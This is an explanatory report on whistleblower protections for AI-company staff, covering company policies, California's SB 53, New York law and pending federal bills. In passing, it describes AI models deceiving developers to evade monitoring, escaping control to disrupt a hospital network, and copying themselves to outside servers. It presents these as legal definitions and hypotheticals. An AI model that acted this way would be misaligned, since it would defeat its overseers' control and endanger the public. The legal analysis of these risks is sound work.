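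The channel covers only breaches of commitments in the RSP. Because version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development, an employee who thinks the company is continuing without adequate safeguards may have no breach to report, even though the danger would be the same as before. Anthropic told the Institute that it also covers credible safety concerns that violate no specific policy. But outsiders cannot read the internal policy on wider misconduct, and it is unclear how Anthropic would handle this employee's concern. Anthropic says staff can also use an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

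Anthropic's 2024 promise about non-disparagement clauses seems to remain in some form after the 2026 rewrite of the RSP. The Institute gave Anthropic 9 out of 10 in 2026 for stating that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. On the same item, Google also scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0.

### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from an international standard for whistleblowing systems, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU Directive, and added several about AI. A company scored zero on any item for which the Institute had no information. The average scores were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI.

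The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, even though OpenAI's policy describes it. It also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate route for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI could not find one in the same policy. Switching either score between zero and ten would move OpenAI's average by about a quarter of a point, nearly the whole gap between first and third place.

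Google's score is harder to trust because its policy is private. The Institute gave Google full marks for protecting staff who go to the media as a last resort. But Google DeepMind's London staff expressed frustration over legally binding secrecy in November, which is hard to reconcile with that score, although a policy could protect staff in narrow circumstances and still require strict secrecy in ordinary cases. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

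Meta's average has more than doubled since late 2025, when it was 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Some of that gain may come from a catastrophic-risk protocol that Meta was still writing when it answered the 2026 survey.

The Institute found no evidence that any of the five companies measures how well its system works, has an outside auditor certify it, or monitors for retaliation for a year after a case closes. Only Google received any credit for letting people appeal the outcome of an investigation.

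Independent experts also graded the companies' overall governance, including their structure and treatment of staff. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Some reviewers thought several companies' conduct did not match their policies. They marked Meta down for enforcing its non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. But the evidence they received included unproven allegations and a retaliation claim against Google that a UK tribunal had dismissed.

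AIWI's campaign, which has more than 35 signatories, rates companies on whether outsiders can read their whistleblowing policies. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its full policy and Level 2 by also publishing results, such as how many reports it received and how many whistleblowers later left. AIWI puts only OpenAI at Level 1 and no company at Level 2. It does not give Anthropic Level 1, probably because Anthropic has published only the part of its policy about the RSP. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing these policies because they contain no trade secrets. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

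AIWI has also reviewed OpenAI's policy in more detail, with help from lawyers and whistleblowing scholars. It made 13 recommendations on the three-page 2024 version and discussed them with OpenAI's leaders. The 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of them, although OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives, and it found no right of appeal. The policy also did not promise the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for the anonymous channel.

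These two sets of ratings are not independent, because AIWI supported the Institute's research on the quality of whistleblowing policies and used the Institute's data when it assessed OpenAI.

### Can a company judge itself?

On the day it is made, an internal report can reach someone with the power to delay a launch. Colleagues can repeat the test and already know the model, which a government official might need weeks to understand. A report that stays inside the company also reveals nothing to rivals or hostile states.

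Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal reporting works. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer major lawsuits and fewer, smaller government fines. The study does not show that reporting caused the difference. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, but well-run companies may also get into less trouble and make it easier for staff to speak up.

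The main objection to internal reporting is that the people who review a safety report work for a company that may lose money and fall behind its rivals if they uphold it. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers, who must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government.

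AIWI adds that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. They would make up most cases even if reporting to an official were just as risky, because most people try their employer first. About three-quarters of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had done so, according to the agency's 2021 report.

Having a company judge its own conduct is a bigger problem for some warnings than for others. AIWI suggests that insiders ask how likely senior managers are to be unaware of the issue. If a team has hidden a failed test, executives may be glad to learn of it, and an internal channel could work very well. If a researcher objects that building superintelligence at the current speed is reckless, her executives have already heard the argument many times, and some have made it themselves, but they have decided to continue. OpenAI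 asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. That is sensible advice for most disputes, but people can meet all those conditions and still release something catastrophic.

Staff also have to trust a channel before they will use it. AIWI concluded from its interviews that many current and former insiders do not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. This is one person's account, but telling managers would deter the staff the training is meant for.

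Internal reporting could be more credible if concerns went to someone independent of the company. The Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta full marks for having a channel run by an outside provider. But if the provider only passes messages along, the company still makes every decision. A stronger version would let an outside expert examine the model, question staff and report directly to the board. The Right to Warn signatories asked for something similar in 2024. The company would have to share confidential information with more people, and a review might delay a launch that turned out to be safe. The board could still reject the expert's advice, but it would know that someone with no stake in the launch had objected.

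Easier changes would also help. OpenAI could let researchers appeal directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and companies could publish how many safety reports they receive and how often those reports change a decision. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether an internal report has ever stopped a company from releasing a frontier model.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT because she was concerned it would harm users' well-being and children's safety, according to *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026) in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Sam Altman defended the feature as treating adult users like adults.

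According to Landymore on the news site Futurism, OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the ...".

Both accounts fit the public facts. A person who objects to a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a weak complaint to get rid of a critic. The timing looks suspicious but proves little. An executive in charge of product policy probably objects to many plans as part of her job, so almost any dismissal would follow some disagreement.

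To judge the dismissal, an outsider would need to know whether the colleague complained before she opposed the feature, whether OpenAI has dismissed other people for similar conduct, and whether those who dismissed her were also pushing for the launch. OpenAI holds most of this evidence. If its lawyers took part in an internal investigation, it might claim legal privilege over some of the records and withhold them in a lawsuit. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not rule this out.

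OpenAI issued its current policy at about the time Beiermeister left. A concern like hers would count as an AI safety concern under that policy, which covers possible harm to customers. But the policy would protect her only if OpenAI had dismissed her for raising the concern, and under company procedure, OpenAI's own staff would investigate whether that was the reason.

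## What do California and other US states protect?

Since 1 January 2026, a researcher at a frontier developer in California has had two main state laws to rely on. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if nothing illegal has happened. The state's general whistleblower statute protects all employees, but only when they report lawbreaking. SB 53 also broadens what the general statute covers, because some reckless conduct that used to be lawful now violates SB 53.

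### The companies and employees SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. About 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, would take nearly four months to do that many. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California regulates.

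Frontier developers may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are classed as "large" and must also publish a safety framework and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law's whistleblower chapter lists four kinds of incident:

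- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. (Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.)

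A researcher who tests whether models can help build biological weapons is clearly covered. A security engineer who guards the weights probably is too. An engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming test result probably isn't, because nobody made her responsible for the risk. The law's wording leaves it unclear whether someone is "responsible" if safety is a small part of her job. The law also doesn't mention former employees, so a researcher who resigns before reporting may lose its protection.

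### What covered staff may report, and to whom

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk makes her company's activities a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, or that the company has broken its duties under SB 53. She can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't list the press or the public as recipients. She doesn't have to tell the company before reporting to one of the listed authorities.

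Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the law does not specify which attorney general it means or whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first uncertainty probably doesn't matter, because the law lets covered staff use a hotline run by California's attorney general, and the US attorney general is a federal authority anyway. The doubt about Congress is more serious, since a researcher might naturally take her concerns to a senator who is investigating her employer.

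The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports of safety incidents. A researcher who suspects lawbreaking could tell that office and rely on the general statute, which covers reports to any government agency. But if the danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects her for reporting it to the attorney general but perhaps not to the emergency office.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

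- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The whistleblower chapter applies this definition to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, so staff can also report dangers from its smaller models. Human extinction would exceed the 50-death threshold, but a researcher who fears it must also show reasonable cause to think that her company's activities pose a specific danger. This is harder to show because the system she fears may not exist yet.

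The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects to the last exclusion and gives the example of atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people and damaged the health of others. The exclusion could also matter for AI, because the US Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 might not protect a researcher who reports that a lawful military use of her company's model could kill thousands of people. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract or where federal law pre-empts it.

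### An incident just below the line

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and disrupts a hospital network. Fifty people die or are seriously injured, and the damage comes to $900 million. A safety researcher at the company wants to tell the attorney general what happened. The incident meets neither of the law's thresholds, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the two kinds of harm can't be combined to meet one.

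She may still have protection, because the definition depends on the risk of future harm, not the number of people already hurt. If the model is still running and could do the same to a larger hospital network, the incident is good evidence of a catastrophic risk. If the company has shut the model down, she would have to explain what danger remains.

Her second option is to report that the company has broken the law. Loss of control that injures even one person is a critical safety incident, and the company must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the company conceals the incident, the researcher can report the concealment, and the 50-person threshold does not apply.

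The outcome could be different if nobody lost control of the model. Suppose a user asks it for help with a nerve agent and kills 50 people. The company might argue that it has nothing to report, because no catastrophic risk materialized and the model did what the user wanted. The researcher would then have to rely on the risk of a deadlier attack. She would probably have a strong case, since a model that can help someone kill 50 people can usually help someone kill more than 50.

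The threshold matters more when harm accumulates over many incidents. If a model contributed to one death in each of a thousand incidents, the total would be 20 times the threshold, but no single incident would reach it. A covered employee could report that pattern under SB 53 only if the company had also violated one of its duties.

### When a company breaks its own safety framework

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights and how it manages models that only its own staff use. A company that doesn't follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

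This duty could protect the employee in LawAI's example, whose company releases a model despite tests showing that it can help users make a biological weapon. If the company's framework forbids releasing such a model until certain safeguards work, releasing it without them violates SB 53, and an employee who reports the release is reporting a violation of the law.

However, the company still writes the rules, so it can choose weak or vague commitments. It can also change them later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a developer weakened a commitment in its framework, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development, only covered employees could still report the danger.

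Staff can also report breaches of a developer's other duties. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company told the public that a model could not help with weapons when its own tests showed otherwise, an employee could report the contradiction. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

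Enforcing these duties depends heavily on insiders. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the state receives only summaries of the internal risk assessments. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The staff who run the tests and can read the unredacted framework are among the few people who can tell whether the company follows it.

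The penalty is small for companies of this size. Even a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for a violation. A public finding that it had ignored its own safety rules might cost it more than the fine.

### The anonymous channel

Large developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered staff can report anonymously. The employee only needs to believe in good faith that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response.

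At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, that person doesn't receive it. Whether a safety concern reaches the company's leadership no longer depends entirely on a manager or compliance team. This requirement could matter because several companies' own whistleblowing policies leave the board's role unclear.

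The law does not require the board to act, or anyone outside the company to investigate. Anonymity may also be hard to preserve. If only four people saw a test result, their manager can probably guess which of them reported it, especially if one had already objected in a meeting.

Every frontier developer must tell covered staff about their rights. It can post a notice at work, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure she acknowledges it. These notices may help staff work out whether they are covered, because an employee who receives one has some evidence that her employer considers her covered.

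### Proving retaliation

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than it would be in an ordinary lawsuit, where the person suing normally has to prove the whole case. Suppose a safety tester reports a danger to the attorney general in March, and in May her employer dismisses her for using an unapproved messaging app. The case would proceed in two steps:

1. The tester must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. It doesn't have to be the main reason.
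2. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

The second standard is much higher than "more likely than not". The company might meet it if it has dismissed other people for using the same app, but probably won't if half her team used the app and only she lost her job. The rule suits disputes inside AI companies because it makes the company, which holds most of the records, explain the dismissal.

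The tester could also ask a court for a temporary order, perhaps to get her job back until the trial. She would need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. The court must consider whether refusing the order would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If the court grants the order, it stays in force during any appeal. The company can still discipline her for something unrelated.

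If she wins, the court can make the company pay her reasonable legal fees. But Luskin notes that the law does not expressly provide for back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and sets no time limit for bringing a claim. The law firm Greenberg Traurig tells employers in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that covered staff may seek damages for any harm they suffer. That may be right, since SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, but its own text mentions only legal fees and court orders. The law also offers no reward for reporting, and its $1 million penalty applies to breaches of a company's safety duties, not to retaliation.

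Luskin adds that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a company could try to keep the dispute out of court.

SB 53's protection of employees' equity is also uncertain. The Public Press points out that the law does not mention the threats to vested equity that OpenAI used before 2024. But the law forbids retaliation in general terms, and taking back an employee's equity because she made a protected report seems an obvious example. The article also appears to misread a provision on falling share prices as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover. The provision excludes lost share value when calculating whether an incident caused $1 billion in property damage, and does not affect what a company owes a whistleblower.

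### How the late amendments narrowed the law

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the Public Press. Legislators amended the bill on 29 August 2025 and again on 5 September, shortly before passing it. The later changes limited protection to employees with responsibility for safety risks.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections to address opposition, which left outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, unprotected. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A spokesman for Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, as reported in San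 Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details.

Some early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the narrower scope threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove that a danger would cause enough damage to qualify. The threshold is high, as she suggests, but the law requires reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof that it will happen.

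Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger before anyone gets hurt, or a violation that never hurts anyone. The Public Press makes a more serious error when it reports that the law generally protects staff only after harm has occurred. Most of the incidents on the law's list of critical safety incidents involve harm, but that list defines which jobs the law covers.

The criticism of whom SB 53 covers is stronger. SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. The Public Press also compared SB 53 with the federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which protect employees and contractors in any role. It estimates that SB 53 excludes thousands of junior and mid-level staff. The true number depends on how courts interpret "responsible", but people who build models without assessing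 their risks make up a large part of any AI company's staff.

Greenberg Traurig suggests that some contractors might be covered, because California interprets "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers of the same person. That protection is uncertain, though, because legislators deliberately removed contractors from the bill, and a court might infer that they meant to exclude contractors.

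### The case for a narrow law

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the law unfairly against their employers. He said the group took the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously and wanted to balance them against protecting the public.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to any whistleblower rules specific to one industry. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, they argued that California's existing law has a clear boundary because it covers only illegal conduct. They wrote that researchers developing new technology often disagree about what is risky, so the meaning of a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" is open to dispute.

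Their argument about clarity is reasonable, because a company can check its conduct against a statute but can't know in advance which risks an employee will consider catastrophic. That is a reason to define the danger carefully, as SB 53 does with its numerical thresholds. It doesn't justify protecting a bioweapons tester who reports a danger but not an engineer who reports it after seeing the same test result.

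The trade-secret argument against extending SB 53 to more staff is weaker than it first appears. The law protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, so extending it would not allow any of the added staff to give secrets to a newspaper or a rival. It also exempts employees' reports from California's public records act. If more staff were covered, more people would send sensitive information to the government, which could leak it or be hacked, but the companies' own reports carry the same risk.

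The best defence of the narrow version may be that it was a political compromise. The broader SB 1047 never became law, while SB 53 passed with Anthropic's support. A limited law that protects some people is more useful to a bioweapons tester than a better one that the governor vetoes. The cuts may still have been unnecessary, and the public record does not show which of them Newsom or the companies insisted on.

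### California's general whistleblower statute

An engineer outside the narrow group that SB 53 covers can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. It protects employees in any role who have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They can report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. The statute also protects testimony to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

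Kodama and Chen explain that all employees based in California can report breaches of SB 53, such as false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and violations of a company's published safety policy. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people who are not covered employees.

Protection for an engineer with no safety role can therefore depend on the wording of her company's framework. She can report that managers skipped a particular test if the company promised in the framework to run it before every release. If the company promised only to consider appropriate testing, she may have no violation to report, even though the danger is the same. A covered employee in the same situation could report the danger itself.

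SB 53 may also help staff who sue for wrongful dismissal, because it gives them a specific statute to cite under the public-policy exception, which Luskin notes is available in California.

### New York and Illinois

New York protects more people than SB 53 does and sets a lower threshold for danger. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to involve AI, threaten more than 50 people or come from a single incident. Since 2022, the section has also covered former employees and some independent contractors.

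Like SB 53, the law protects reports to a supervisor or a public body but not to the press. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. A researcher who works in California generally cannot rely on the law.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53, but Kodama and Chen note that it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to write more detailed frameworks. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had separate whistleblower protections for employees and contractors, according to the Assembly committee. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, the plan was to rely on the state's existing whistleblower law, the Public Press reported. AI staff may have lost little,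 since that law, section 740, already covers reports of danger. Once the RAISE Act is in force, staff will also be able to report breaches of it as violations of law.

The table applies the three whistleblower laws to the same reports. The last column assumes that the person works in New York.

| Report | SB 53 | California's general statute | New York's section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester tells a state attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Protected, if she told her employer first or an exception applies |
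| An engineer with no safety role reports the same danger | Probably not protected | Not protected | Protected on the same terms |
| The engineer reports that her company broke its legally required framework | Probably not protected | Protected | Protected on the same terms |
| An outside red-teamer reports a danger that breaks no law | Not protected, unless the law treats her as an employee | Not protected | Protected if she is among the contractors covered |
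| Any of them tells a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

LawAI noted that Illinois also has a general statute that covers substantial and specific dangers to health or safety. An AI engineer with no safety role who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore be better protected in New York or Illinois than in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters.

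### Auditors and the laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI systems. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for auditing whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

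AB 1405 may partly fill the gap that SB 53 left for auditors. A version of the bill from before its signing, summarised in the California Legislature's *AB 1405*, would prohibit AI auditors from preventing specified whistleblowing by their employees or retaliating against them for it. An auditing firm could not, for example, punish an employee for reporting that the firm had hidden a client's failed safety test. But the rule would not bind the developer, which could respond to an unwelcome report by hiring a different firm next time. That gives auditors a reason to discourage such reports.

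Newsom signed further AI laws on 30 September, his last day to act on bills before he leaves office in January. According to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, they restrict how employers use AI on their staff, for example by barring them from relying on AI to decide to dismiss someone. These laws address a different problem from SB 53, but Newsom left open calling legislators back for a special session on AI.

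### What the public can learn about SB 53's use

From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must give the governor and legislature an annual summary of the reports that covered employees have made. Until the first summary appears, the public has no official count of how many people have used the law. The figures will be anonymous and combined, and the Assembly committee expected them not to identify the developers. Readers might learn that staff made ten reports in a year but not whether all ten were about the same company.

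## What does US federal law protect, and what would the pending bills change?

Congress has passed separate whistleblower statutes for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, often after a scandal, but no general one for private companies and none written for AI. Sayidali and colleagues trace the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act to the financial crisis of 2008.

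A researcher may therefore have little legal protection if she tells an official that a lawful model endangers the public, unless she works in one of the few states that protect reports of danger. Securities law helps her only if the company has also broken it, for example by misleading investors. The statutes for federal contractors might help if her employer is one. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect her more directly, but it was still pending in November 2026 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

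### Securities law

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe to be certain kinds of fraud or a breach of an SEC rule. They can report to a federal agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to someone at work who supervises them or can investigate. Alphabet and Meta are public companies, so section 806 covers AI researchers at Google and Meta in the United States. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who work abroad, such as Google DeepMind's staff in London.

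Section 806 protects a report about a danger to the public only if the danger involves one of these violations. A tester who finds that a model could help someone make a nerve agent has not found fraud. She would have a better claim if the company had told investors it had tested the model for this and she knew it hadn't.

The Dodd-Frank Act offers larger remedies, including twice the lost pay, and lets employees go straight to court. It also covers private companies. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. A researcher who told her manager first, as most people do, and was fired the next day would have no claim under it.

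Sarbanes-Oxley also shows that whistleblower protection can depend heavily on how a law defines an employee. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the law's whistleblower provision, complained that the Labor Department had read it so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress responded by adding subsidiaries in 2010, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by supporters of the pending bill. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

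A separate part of Sarbanes-Oxley makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues note that this provision is narrow and wouldn't cover a report to Congress, or a report to the FBI about a danger that involves no crime.

Section 806 would cover a private AI company once it went public. The section applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, so publishing a prospectus isn't enough. Anthropic has published a prospectus for a public share sale, and its coverage would start when the registration takes effect. The same rule applies to OpenAI. Employees of both companies would then have federal protection for reporting securities violations internally, which Dodd-Frank doesn't give them.

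A listing would also give staff more to report, because a public company has to keep making statements to investors, some of which may be about safety. If Anthropic told investors that it ran a particular test before every model release, an employee who knew it had skipped the test could report a misleading statement. But Anthropic's prospectus already warns of a possible existential threat to humanity, and the more candid a company is with investors about a danger, the harder it is for an employee to claim that it misled them. Securities law can also punish a company for lying about a dangerous model without stopping it from releasing the model.

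### Employees of federal contractors

Two similar statutes protect employees of companies that hold federal contracts or grants. One covers contracts and grants from the Defense Department and NASA, and the other covers those from most other agencies. Employees can report gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste of federal money, lawbreaking related to a contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can report to Congress, an agency's inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, or a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct.

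The whistleblower laws for federal contractors are the existing federal laws most likely to protect an AI researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law. They require reports of mismanagement or lawbreaking to relate to a federal contract but don't mention that requirement for reports of danger, so it is unclear how closely a danger must relate to the contract. If a tester reported a danger in a consumer chatbot, the company would probably argue that a law about federal contracts can't cover a product the government never bought. The tester could answer that Congress left the requirement out for dangers.

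Whether a frontier developer counts as a contractor may also change from year to year. Four frontier developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025, worth up to $200 million each. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over military use of its models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Two researchers who find the same danger could therefore have different federal protection if only one works for a company that sells to the government. OpenAI's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from many of the usual contracting rules, so a court might not treat it as a contract when deciding whether a researcher is protected.

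A government contract can also give staff a financial reason to report. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. An employee might be able to sue under it if a developer falsely certified that a model met a safety requirement in its contract. The law would not cover a developer that openly sold the government a dangerous model, because the developer would have made no false claim.

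The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act in April 2026, and the House listed it for floor action on 30 November. It would protect contractors' staff who refuse an order that would break the law, and stop federal officials from asking a contractor to retaliate. If the House passes the Senate's text unchanged, it goes to the president. The bill would help only those AI staff whose employer has federal business.

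Another bill would give those staff more violations to report. S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September, would require the largest AI suppliers to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that poses an acute national security risk, and to report security incidents such as the theft of model weights. An employee who knew her company had hidden a theft could then report a breach related to its contract. But under the bill, suppliers would also report how they guard against insider threats, and a security team might mistake an employee for a spy when she is gathering evidence for an inspector general.

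### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: who and what it covers

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792 in the Senate, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. California's SB 53 covers only employees responsible for addressing safety risks, so the federal bill would protect the engineers and former staff that SB 53 leaves out.

The law defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a covered person for work. A nurse who reported a dangerous diagnostic system to a regulator could therefore use the law, and so could a researcher at OpenAI. The definition of AI is also broad, but it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

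The bill covers two kinds of report. The first is about an **AI security vulnerability**, a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, even if no one has done so yet. The weak security that Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders described at OpenAI fits this definition. An escaped model fits less well, because the bill requires that a "person" could acquire the system, and a model might copy itself to an outside server without anyone acquiring it.

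The second kind of report is about an **AI violation**, which can mean either of two things:

- a breach of federal law related to developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The first of these would cover little at present, because Congress has passed few laws specifically about AI. It would not cover a company's breach of its published safety framework in violation of SB 53. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to include breaches of state AI laws, because otherwise the federal law would protect less than some state laws do. They accept that this would add legal complications, but it would be odd for a federal law on AI whistleblowing to leave out breaches of SB 53, the main AI safety statute in the state where most of the companies are.

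Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, stresses that whistleblowers would not have to prove that a law was broken. This is the bill's main advantage over most existing statutes, and it depends on the second meaning of "AI violation". Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, but its wording is narrower because the employer must also have failed to respond appropriately to that danger.

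Gitau and colleagues, including all three writers of that description, had criticised this wording a month earlier. They say no other federal whistleblower law contains such a requirement, and that whistleblowers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. An employer could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a meeting or a small change to a filter. They recommend deleting the phrase.

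Their criticism is mostly right, although the burden is lighter than they imply, because a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The wording causes more trouble for the first person to notice a danger. If a tester finds an alarming result and tells her manager the same day, the company hasn't yet had time to respond inadequately. If it dismisses her the next day, she would have to argue that she reasonably believed it had already failed to respond, or that the dismissal was itself the failure. She would be safer if she had waited for her employer to ignore her, so the wording encourages delay in a law meant to promote safety.

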